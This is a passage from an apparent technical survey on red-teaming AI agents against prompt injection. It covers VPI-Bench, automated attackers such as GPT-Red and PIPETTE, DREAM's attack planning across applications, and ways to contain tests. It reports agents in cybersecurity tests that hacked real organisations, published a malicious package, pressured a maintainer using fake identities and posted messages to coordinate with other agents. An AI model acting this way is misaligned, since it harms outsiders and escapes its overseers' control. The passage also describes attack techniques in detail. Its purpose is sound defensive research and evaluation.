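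The two environments also make the results harder to interpret. These are the shares of test cases in which the attack fully succeeded against the same model, Sonnet 3.7, averaged over three runs:

| Imitated platform | Computer-use agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

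Cao and colleagues suggest that the computer-use agents did better because Anthropic's framework includes defences that the browser agents lacked. That could explain the first three rows but not the last two. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases and environments, so the comparison can't show how much the defences helped. Running both in the same container on the same cases would have given a clearer answer.

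VPI-Bench also shows that an accurate copy of an application isn't enough if the task or the attack looks out of place. Attacks on the computer-use agents succeeded least often on the BBC pages. Cao and colleagues attribute this to pop-ups being unusual on the BBC's site and to the user asking only for a news summary. The second reason seems more convincing, because the pop-up didn't deter the browser agents. It is also supported by a separate experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary of them. A tester who gave the office assistant only summaries to write could therefore get a reassuring result even in a perfect replica of the company's mailbox.

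### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing the records of 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. Six had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

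The six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that tests AI models before their release. The agents had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

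In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The agent used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic notes that this model, its newest, was the only one to stop, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

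Early in the Mythos 5 run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had certified its connections and partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. An agent that looks for clues like these might behave differently in a replica than in a customer's mailbox.

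The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Other customers of Irregular had similar problems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an OpenAI model had used the same kind of opening to compromise a website that shared its name with a fictional target. Meta said it had learned of its own case from Irregular and was still investigating, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Irregular traced the cases to a single problem in its test environment. In November, its chief executive said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

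The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. AISI adds that most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

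In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some task prompts were set up wrongly and led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

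One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used this material, so their runs began under different conditions from the earlier ones. Restoring a test machine to its starting state doesn't remove what an agent has posted on a public website, so a test can be fully reset only if it is also contained.

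In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said people had lumped together different failures: OpenAI's agents found a way out, an accident connected Anthropic's and Meta's tests to the internet, and AISI allowed the connection. He thought all of them lacked monitoring. This is slightly too strong for AISI, whose general security monitoring did catch the problem, but only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

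All these agents were told to hack something, and in Anthropic's and AISI's tests they ran without the usual safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The office assistant has no such instructions, but whenever the fraudster's planted email works, it will try to send money or bank details to an outsider. If the fraudster's invented address happens to belong to a real person and the test environment lets mail out, a successful attack will send a real email to a stranger.

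### Keeping a test inside its boundary

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. The agent should have no internet access by default, and the environment's only outside connection should be to the model's own API. Most of these practices also make sense for testing the office assistant. The fraudster's mailbox and bank account should be inside the test environment, so that a state check can find any stolen money or data sent there. Invented companies should use web addresses with endings such as ".example", which internet standards reserve for this purpose, so that a fictional supplier can't share its address with a real one.

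Blocking the internet can make a test less realistic or harder to run. AISI had allowed access so its agents could download the tools they needed. A local store of approved software would supply some of those tools, but the store also needs protection. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy for a package registry, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

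The passwords, access keys and bank details inside the environment should be fakes that work only there. The key for the model's API is real, so Anthropic says testers should keep it outside the environment. Fake credentials limit what the tester can lose, but they don't protect anyone else. In the Irregular cases, the agents took real credentials from the organisations they broke into.

The tester should check the boundary before the run instead of trusting the configuration. Anthropic wants its partners to verify the settings before every evaluation and then have the model look for a way out under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The instructions should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task as intended often look for other ways.

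A person or an automated monitor has to watch each run. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape from the test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the office assistant, such a monitor should watch the boundary of the test environment but allow simulated payments. Blocking every suspicious payment would prevent the outcome the test is meant to measure and make the assistant look safer than it is.

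Anthropic advises testers to state in the prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). That works well when the agent's task is to hack a particular target. But telling the office assistant not to send data outside the company would add a defence that the deployed assistant doesn't have, and would probably lower the ASR. In that case it is better to enforce the limit in the network, where it doesn't change what the model reads.

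The tester also needs to decide in advance who can stop the test and what happens next. Within an hour of its alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also withdrew internal access to the most capable models, reviewed the other runs, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, changed how it designs its evaluations, and could resume most of them. These practices remain largely voluntary. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop shared standards and isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

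A company that pays an outside evaluator to test its assistant can't easily check any of this. The Record quoted a critic of Irregular's public account who said nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader", since it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for checking them. SC Media's commentary suggests that buyers ask whether the evaluator could tell them, months later, if a faulty configuration had affected their runs. To do so, the evaluator would need a record of which version and settings each run used, who approved them and what had changed since the last run. It needs much of the same information to rebuild the environment and repeat the test.

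## Attackers that learn from the target's responses

Once the tester can reset the office, an attacker whose email fails can change the message and try again from the same starting state. People can do this by hand, but many recent tests use a second language model as the attacker because it can make thousands of attempts.

### The loop

The attacker starts with a goal, such as getting $2,000 paid to an outside account, and proposes an attack, such as an invoice line with new bank details. The tester's software puts the invoice in the mailbox, the assistant carries out the employee's request, and a check shows whether the money moved. If it didn't, the attacker tries to work out why and revises the attack. It puts the text where the assistant is more likely to read it if the assistant never opened the invoice, or writes a more convincing story if the assistant read the line and ignored it.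 The software then resets the office, and the cycle repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive" in this field. Machine learning researchers often use the word for an attacker who knows which defence the target has. Security researchers use it for one who refines an attack through repeated contact with the target, which is the meaning used here. The fraudster in the office specification is adaptive only in this second sense.

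Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing, because ten different emails have more chances to succeed than one. To measure what learning adds, the tester has to compare an attacker who revises its attempts in response to the target with one who makes the same number of independent attempts.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made this comparison in *GPT-Red* while developing an automated attacker of the same name. In their tasks, the attacker tries to make a model break a higher-priority instruction, such as one from its developer. With the same number of queries, the attacker that revised its attacks succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest when it had many queries.

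The benefit of adapting is less certain for agents connected to business software. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) found that retrying raised the attack success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and that adapting to the target's responses added another 8.3 points. The second figure comes from 96 scenarios and has a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +21 points, so adapting may have added nothing. Dingeto and Leeney say the comparison confirms both effects, but the evidence for the second is too weak to support that. Their attacker also had little chance to learn, since it had at most five attempts and 64.8% of its successful attacks in the main test worked on the first attempt.

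### What the attacker gets to see

The office fraudster learns little from a failed email, while DTap's attacker gets feedback based on the trajectory. Besides the trajectory and comments from judge models, GPT-Red often gets log-likelihoods, which show how much probability the target model assigned to each piece of text. These could show that a failed attack had made the harmful payment more likely, even though the assistant's visible behaviour had not changed. The attacker could then build on that attempt instead of abandoning it.

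The failure of an attacker with all this information is stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of someone who can only check a bank balance. But if the attacker succeeds, the tester still doesn't know whether a real fraudster would have found the same attack.

An attacker can get more feedback without getting more power over the environment. In each task, GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files. Programs and models check its attacks and reject those that break the rules, for example by not matching the format of a genuine tool response. However, GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message, which an outsider who emails the office assistant normally wouldn't.

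### Attackers built from prompts

The simplest automated attacker is an existing language model with instructions, tools and notes, such as DTap-Red, the attacker on the DTap platform. Chen and colleagues give it a harmful goal and its state check. It first searches its memory for earlier attacks on similar goals, including failures, then chooses from a library of more than 200 strategies. Some strategies are algorithms that disguise an instruction, and others are advice about what to write and where to put it. For example, a forged conversation in which the user seems to approve a payment belongs in email or chat, while a phishing link works better in a public review. DTap-Red explores widely at first and later relies more on what has worked.

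After each run, the state check determines whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, a separate model, the refinement judge, reads the trajectory and suggests what to change. Separating these roles is sensible because a wrong diagnosis may waste one of the ten attempts but can't turn a failed attack into a recorded success.

The attacker's memory makes it harder to compare assistants. If a tester used DTap-Red on one assistant and then on another, the second would face a more experienced attacker. The tester should reset both the mailbox and the attacker's memory between assistants. The published DTap comparison avoids this problem because every agent faced the same finished attacks. The main DTap experiments don't test the attacker without its memory or strategy library, so they can't show how much each contributes.

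*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates harmful goals from a description of the agent's tools and a list of broad risks, whereas DTap's experts wrote theirs by hand. For the office assistant and the risk "leaking private information", a model might list bank details, salaries and passwords. It then writes test cases for each one, using the cases it has already written to try to vary the sequence of tool calls or the planted content. Bank details might leave by email or in a calendar invitation, and the request for them could come from the employee or from a supplier's message. Zhou and colleagues report about 2.5 times the variety of harmful outcomes and twice the variety of tool-call sequences that other generation methods produced.

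SIRAJ then refines each case using the trajectories of failed attempts. The attacker must keep the original harm, tool sequence and intent. Otherwise, an attacker that couldn't get the bank details might ask for the company's public phone number and count the reply as a success.

Diagnosing failures takes some reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded against a GPT-5 agent in 25.5% of cases when it reasoned before writing an attack and 17.6% when it didn't. Large models are better at this but expensive to run thousands of times. The team therefore collected successful attacks by the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. The examples included short reasoning in a fixed order: what the case is for, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to try and how to apply them. After further training by trial and error, the small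 model's attack success rate had more than doubled and exceeded DeepSeek-R1's.

AgentRedBench tests agents on simulated versions of 24 business services, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. In each of its 215 scenarios, the attacker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes new text for every run and gets comments from a judge model after a failed attack. Most attacks exploit details the user left out. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email a summary to a customer's account owner, and a planted note gives a new address for such summaries.

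Across eight models, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney, of the software company StackOne, describe these rates as upper bounds because they filtered the scenarios using Haiku. They also counted partial successes. They rely more on the models' ranking, but Haiku was one of the eight models, so using it to choose the scenarios could have affected the ranking too.

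Two of the five attack types had ASRs of only 0% to 2%. Dingeto and Leeney attribute this to explicit limits in the user's request, such as an instruction to update only the description. The request to the office assistant, "pay this week's supplier invoices", has no such limit. If the tester added "only to accounts on the approved list", the same attacker would probably do worse.

### Attackers trained by trial and error

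DTap-Red stores what it learns as notes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. In a common version, the attacker writes a group of candidate attacks for one goal and the software tries them all. Each attack gets a reward *r* of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The training software then calculates

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. It makes attacks with a positive *A* more likely in future and attacks with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight attacks work, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward and the attacker learns nothing. An attacker that learns only from success therefore needs a target that it can already beat some of the time.

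He et al. describe two tools of this kind, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train on many tasks before the test. A third, AutoInject, trains during the attack, using the deployed agent's responses on the task being attacked. The tester should count AutoInject's training attempts towards the attack budget, because each one is an attack on the system under test. For the other two, the tester should report what they were trained on.

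That practice can change the result a lot. *PISmith* (2026) reports a test without agents in which more varied training data raised the share of attacks that worked on the first attempt from 87% to 99%. Even with the less varied data, the attacker succeeded every time when given ten attempts. A low ASR on the first attempt may therefore reflect too little variety in the attacker's practice rather than a robust target.

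OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. In each round, the software picks a task, a defending model and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version, which gets no reward if it breaks the rules. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack works, and the defender is rewarded for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

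The team also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Its attack on the live system used forged details that made a message seem to come from an administrator. This is direct evidence that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

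Another test used a version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red could choose the order of the scenarios and apply what it learned in one to the next. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The team ran each attacker three times.

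OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's ASR against the trained model was below 4% in scenarios held out of training. But GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red's methods, so an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

### Same budget, different search

Two adaptive attackers can get very different results from the same number of attempts. He et al. tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and a genetic search on 40 AgentDojo cases. TAP branches each attack into several rewrites and drops those that a judge model scores poorly. The genetic search keeps a varied pool of attacks and develops it over 31 generations of eight attacks each. Both methods used the same small attacker and judge models and had about 250 attempts per case. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, TAP succeeded in 20 of the 40 cases and the genetic search in 37.

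A report that says only "adaptive attack, 250 attempts" would leave out what made the difference here. The attackers in this section differ in other ways too:

| Attacker | Feedback after a failure | Attempts | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap-Red | Trajectory and a model's diagnosis | Up to 10 | State check |
| SIRAJ | Trajectory | Up to 3 when collecting training data | Model judge |
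| AgentRedBench | Comments from a model judge | Up to 5 | Model judge |
| GPT-Red | Often trajectory, log-likelihoods and judges' comments | Limited, varies by task | Depends on the task |
| TAP and genetic search | Trajectory and a score for how close the attack came | Up to 250 and 248 | Check on the finished run |

The ASRs from these tests can't be put into a single ranking, even for the same model.

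### The same trick thousands of times

Developers often collect successful attacks and train the agent to resist them. He and colleagues found that a larger collection may not make the agent safer.

The team ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of them and yielded 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and yielded 4,282. The team then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of attacks, and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger set was hijacked in 19 cases under whichever attack worked best, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set.

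These were hard cases. As Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains, the team picked them because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model. The team also repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second kind of training, in which the agent imitates correct behaviour. These are the numbers of hijacked cases out of 40:

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
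|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is more than two cases. These results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes an agent less safe. Some of the lower numbers also came with a large drop in ordinary task completion. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after imitation training.

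He and colleagues think repetition explains at least part of the gap. An attacker gets the same reward for reusing a trick as for inventing one, so it tends to apply the first trick that works everywhere. RL-Hammer and PISmith both try to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's incentive to explore shrinks once its attacks start to succeed.

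For the office assistant, 500 successful emails might all say that the employee's request is complete and then assign a new task. If the company trained the assistant to ignore that claim, the ASR on those emails could fall to zero, but a forged message from the finance department might still work as well as before.

GPT-Red also often settled on a narrow class of attacks in early experiments with a single defender. The OpenAI team found that training it against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Attacks developed against one of nine defenders didn't always work on the other eight. Variety among defenders is useful for training, but it also means that a test that reuses attacks tailored to one agent may miss the weaknesses of another.

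### Measuring variety by technique

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, measures how an attack redirects the agent rather than how it is worded. First, a language model reads each successful attack and describes its techniques without mentioning the task. One technique might be claiming that the user's task is finished, and another might be presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a task list. An attack may combine several techniques.

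Thousands of attacks produce many near-identical descriptions, so the software converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for a smaller set of basic techniques that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions. In mathematical terms, it chooses *D* and Γ to minimise

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where *X* contains the descriptions, *D* the basic techniques and Γ the amount of each technique in each description. The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises using many techniques at once, and α sets how much that matters.

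When the attacker finds another attack that works, the software selects the known techniques closest to it. A model then grades how fully those techniques explain the attack, and the software converts the grade to a score *E* between 0 and 1. The attacker's reward for variety is *s*(1 − *E*), where *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, so a failed attack gets no reward however original it is. A successful rewording of a familiar trick might have an *E* of 0.9 and get a reward of 0.1, while a successful new technique might get 0.8. The software updates its list of techniques during training and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't increase its reward by returning to an earlier trick.

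With this reward, the attacker succeeded on 70.54% of the 560 combinations, slightly more than PISmith. Qwen3-4B trained on this attacker's attacks was hijacked in 8 of the 40 hard cases, compared with 19 and 11 for the copies trained on the other two collections. Attacks that succeed often during training can therefore still produce a good defence, provided they are varied enough.

The team also measured how well each collection explained a separate family of attacks, which imitate the formatting of a chat. RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's levelled off or fell after the early stages of training. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. The test covered only one family of attacks, and the team hasn't checked the model's grades against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that variety accounts for the whole improvement, and it may not, because PIPETTE's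 collection was also the largest of the three.

The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent differently, for example by teaching it to check that each action serves the user's request. This reduced the genetic search's successes against GPT-OSS-20B from 37 cases to four, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. But the attacker practised only on the original agent, so unlike GPT-Red's self-play, this single round can't find weaknesses that appear only after the agent is hardened.

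A test can cover many attack goals with only one technique. SIRAJ can produce cases with many kinds of harm and many tool sequences, but its attacker could still use the same trick in all of them. A tester should report the variety of both goals and techniques, along with the number of successful attacks. Help Net Security suggests that customers ask vendors how many distinct techniques a test covered, how the agent performed against an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts, and how often the hardened agent still finished its work. Customers would also need to see the list of techniques, because two vendors may divide attacks into techniques differently.

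### How human red teamers compare

Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. They replaced the human competitors' attacks with ones written by models and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best. The original human attacks are also no longer useful as a fixed test, since none of them worked on GPT-5.6 after the team corrected a grading error.

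The competition scenarios specified the goal and where to place the attack, so the comparison mostly measures who writes more effective text. OpenAI's researchers caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. For example, an automated attacker that can only rewrite one email would not have found the access-control problems that NVIDIA's human testers did.

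## Attacks that pass through several applications

The office assistant could pass separate security tests in the mailbox, calendar and payment account, and still pay a fraudster when it uses all three together. Suppose the tests showed that an outsider's email can't make it send money, that an invitation can't make it leak or delete appointments, and that it bases payments only on genuine invoices and the employee's own notes. A fraudster then sends a calendar invitation that gives new bank details for a supplier, and the assistant adds it to the calendar as usual. On Friday the employee asks it to pay the week's invoices. It checks the calendar for due dates, finds the bank details among her notes and pays the fraudster.

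None of the three tests would have marked any of these steps as a failure. The assistant would have distrusted the same text in an email, but in the calendar it looked like something the employee had written. Information can also become dangerous when it moves. An email telling a supplier that invoice 118 is due on Friday is harmless, but a fraudster who learns this can write a much more convincing message about the invoice.

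Testing each application separately misses such attacks because each test starts from a clean state. For example, the payment test never begins with a fraudster's note in the calendar. Combining the separate results doesn't reveal these attacks either. If attacks through mail and attacks through the calendar each succeeded independently in 5% of runs, at least one would succeed in 9.75% of runs that included both. If the tester measured 40% on the whole system, about 30 percentage points would come from the way the applications work together.

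Dingeto and Leeney wrote 49 scenarios for AgentRedBench in which an attack passes through several applications, separate from their main test. They give three reasons why such attacks are harder to stop. Text planted in one application may take effect only when the agent later reads another, it may lie dormant until a later session, and the agent may read from a source that anyone can write to while having permission to act somewhere more sensitive. They also expect the attacker's retries to vary less, because the route through the applications limits what the attacker can change. They have left experiments on these scenarios to a later version.

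### DREAM's planner

DREAM, which Lu and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, searches for such routes automatically. Its attacker can't see the true state of the systems it attacks, so it plans each step from an estimate of that state and updates the estimate after each reply. Planning problems of this kind are called partially observable Markov decision processes.

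The planner draws on a library of 1,986 single-step attacks that a language model wrote in advance, covering 349 simulated environments. Some gather information, some change an environment to prepare for a later attack, and most try to do harm directly. Each attack consists of a request with blanks and a list of the facts needed to fill them. An attack on the payment account might need a supplier's name and an invoice number.

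A knowledge graph carries facts between environments. After a successful step, a language model extracts new facts from the reply and adds them to the graph. Before the next step, the model looks up the facts that the chosen attack needs and uses them to fill in the blanks in that attack.

The library allows about 3 × 10¹⁶ different sequences of five steps, far too many to try. At each step, the software retrieves attacks whose descriptions fit what the planner knows, groups similar ones and keeps the most promising group. The planner then gives each remaining candidate a value:

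*V* = *w*₁ × Score + *w*₂ × Usage + *w*₃ × Bonus

Score reflects how often the attack worked when it was tested alone earlier and how much harm it did. Usage is the share of the facts needed for the attack that the planner already has. The bonus is for strategic progress, such as entering a new environment for the first time or gaining extra permissions.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the planner has learned a supplier's name and an invoice number from the office mailbox. It has two candidates (all numbers here are invented):

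| | Ask for another supplier's emails | Ask to change the supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Mail, already visited | Payments, new |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Usage | 1 of 2 facts known = 0.5 | 2 of 2 facts known = 1 |
| Bonus | 0 | 1 |
| *V* | 0.40 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.55 | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80 |

The planner tries to change the bank details, even though that attack has the lower score on its own. If its attempts keep failing, it goes back to an earlier decision and tries another candidate.

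Lu and colleagues then score the whole chain. A successful step earns its Score, a failed one incurs a fixed penalty, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps:

Score of chain = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a chain with a success worth 0.5, then a failure penalized by 0.2, then a success worth 0.8 scores 0.5 − 0.18 + 0.648, or about 0.97. Without the failed step, it would score 1.22. The paper gives no values for γ, the penalty or the three weights, so anyone repeating the test would have to look for them in the published code.

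### Two chains, one of which got stuck

In one of the published cases, the attacker requests a list of patients from a gene therapy database, claiming it is for a weekly audit, and receives their patient numbers. It moves to a second health system, builds a false identity as a patient and tests a deletion request. Then it returns to the first database and uses one of the numbers to have that patient's genetic data deleted.

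Lu and colleagues present this as a failure that crosses system boundaries, but the patient number came from the same database where the attacker finally used it. The detour through the second system let the attacker practice deletion requests and perhaps seem more legitimate. A tester who allowed two steps in the first database might have found the same weakness without the second system. In another of their cases, which fits the idea better, the attacker mentions an invented "system stability test" to one system after another, until a request to restart something looks like routine work on a test everybody knows about.

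They also describe a chain that failed partway through. The attacker obtained a list of employee numbers and used one to cut off an employee's remote access. Its next eight attempts, on systems that recognise people by face or fingerprint, all failed. An employee number can't replace a face scan, and changing somebody's remote access didn't affect the fingerprint check. This suggests that the office could protect its payment account by requiring something that nobody can learn from the mailbox or the calendar.

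### What the 70% counts

Lu and colleagues ran 100 chains against each of 12 models, with a target length of two to five steps. According to the first version's abstract, attack chains succeed in over 70% of cases for most models. But the attack success rate in the results is the share of individual steps that succeeded, counting steps the planner later abandoned. The chain that got stuck on the fingerprint systems would count as two successes and eight failures.

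How often a chain of attack steps succeeds depends on whether the attacker can retry, as well as on how often each step works. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an attack success rate of 76%. If each step independently had a 76% chance of working, a five-step chain would succeed about 25% of the time without retries and about 74% of the time with one retry at each step.

These are the results for six of the models. The last column comes from a separate breakdown of ASR by kind of harm, such as data leaks and loss of property:

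| Model | ASR per step | Contextual isolation | Average ASR in the breakdown by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 84.2 | 48.3% |
| Grok 4 | 43% | 67.5 | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 52.0 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 49.8 | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 44.9 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 37.8 | 74.2% |

The two ASR columns are hard to reconcile. Claude's ASR is 24% overall, but its rates for individual kinds of harm range from 27.3% to 76.2%, the highest being for data leaks. No weighted average of those rates can be 24%, so the two calculations must count different attempts. The breakdown may leave out steps that the planner abandoned, which would raise the rates of models that often refuse, but that wouldn't explain why Qwen3's rate is lower in the breakdown. The gap between Claude and Qwen3 is 59 points in the overall figures and 26 in the breakdown. Qwen3's overall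 rate of 83% was the highest of three runs, and the other two gave 77% and 76%.

Contextual isolation is meant to measure how well a model keeps an attacker from carrying information across environments. For each chain, Lu and colleagues calculate the percentage of attempted moves between environments that failed, then average over the chains. A chain with no attempted move counts as 100. If half of a model's chains had no attempted move and half the moves in each of the others succeeded, the model would score 75, instead of the 50 it would score if the chains without attempts were excluded. A model that refuses most requests will also refuse most requests that involve a move, so a high score may reflect general caution rather than specific resistance to attacks that cross applications. To distinguish the two, a tester could run the same attack twice, with the key fact coming from another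 application in one run and from the same application in the other.

The team assigned failure types to the attacks in advance, so the paper's rates for each type show which attacks worked. The paper reports that nine of the 12 models had rates above 90% for failing to call necessary tools. It treats this as a tendency to freeze under attack, but nobody established from the trajectories that the models had frozen.

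### Does every extra step make the attack worse?

DREAM's central claim is that steps reinforce each other, so a long chain does more harm than the same steps would do separately. In the revised paper, Lu and colleagues report that five-step chains across five environments have 4.8 times the severity of static baselines. This figure matches a result in the statistical appendix, where they compare chains of *n* steps with the curve 1.19ⁿ. They assumed this curve to represent how severity would grow without reinforcement, and didn't derive it from running static attacks on the same models.

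At five steps the curve gives 2.39, and the median model scored about 4.8 times that, or 11.4. The same calculation from the appendix gives median scores of about 1.0, 3.2, 4.8, 7.3 and 11.4 for chains of one to five steps. The score triples from one step to two, then rises by a factor of about 1.5 with each further step.

Part of the jump comes from how the team sorts the chains. When a chain fails before its planned length, the team uses the longest part that worked. The one-step group therefore includes failed first attempts, while the five-step group contains only attacks that kept working. All 12 models scored below the baseline curve at one step. Lu and colleagues call this result indistinguishable from the baseline, but they tested only for scores above it.

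The rise from two steps to five is harder to dismiss. If every step added the same amount, the score would grow 2.5 times at most, but it grew about 3.6 times, so later steps must have scored higher than earlier ones. Facts from earlier steps may have made worse attacks possible, as the paper argues. But the planner may also try the most harmful attacks last because they need more facts, or only the most vulnerable scenarios may last for five steps. The scoring is also unclear, because the formula adds the rewards while the appendix says the scores multiply, which would itself make the total grow rapidly.

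Crossing into more environments seems to matter less than one might infer from the 4.8. The planner was limited to five steps, so a chain across five environments must have exactly one step in each. Such chains scored about 4.5 times the curve, slightly less than five-step chains in general. The comparison is rough because only ten of the 12 models had any such chains, but it gives no sign that more environments made a five-step attack worse.

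Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate but the highest average severity score for five-step chains (14.4). Lu and colleagues suggest that a capable model does more damage once an attacker gets through. Since Claude blocked three-quarters of all steps, that average may reflect a few unusually successful chains.

A fairer test of reinforcement would give the planner the same library and number of attempts but empty the knowledge graph whenever the planner entered a new environment. If severity fell sharply, the cause would be the loss of facts carried over from earlier environments.

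### An attacker who speaks as the user

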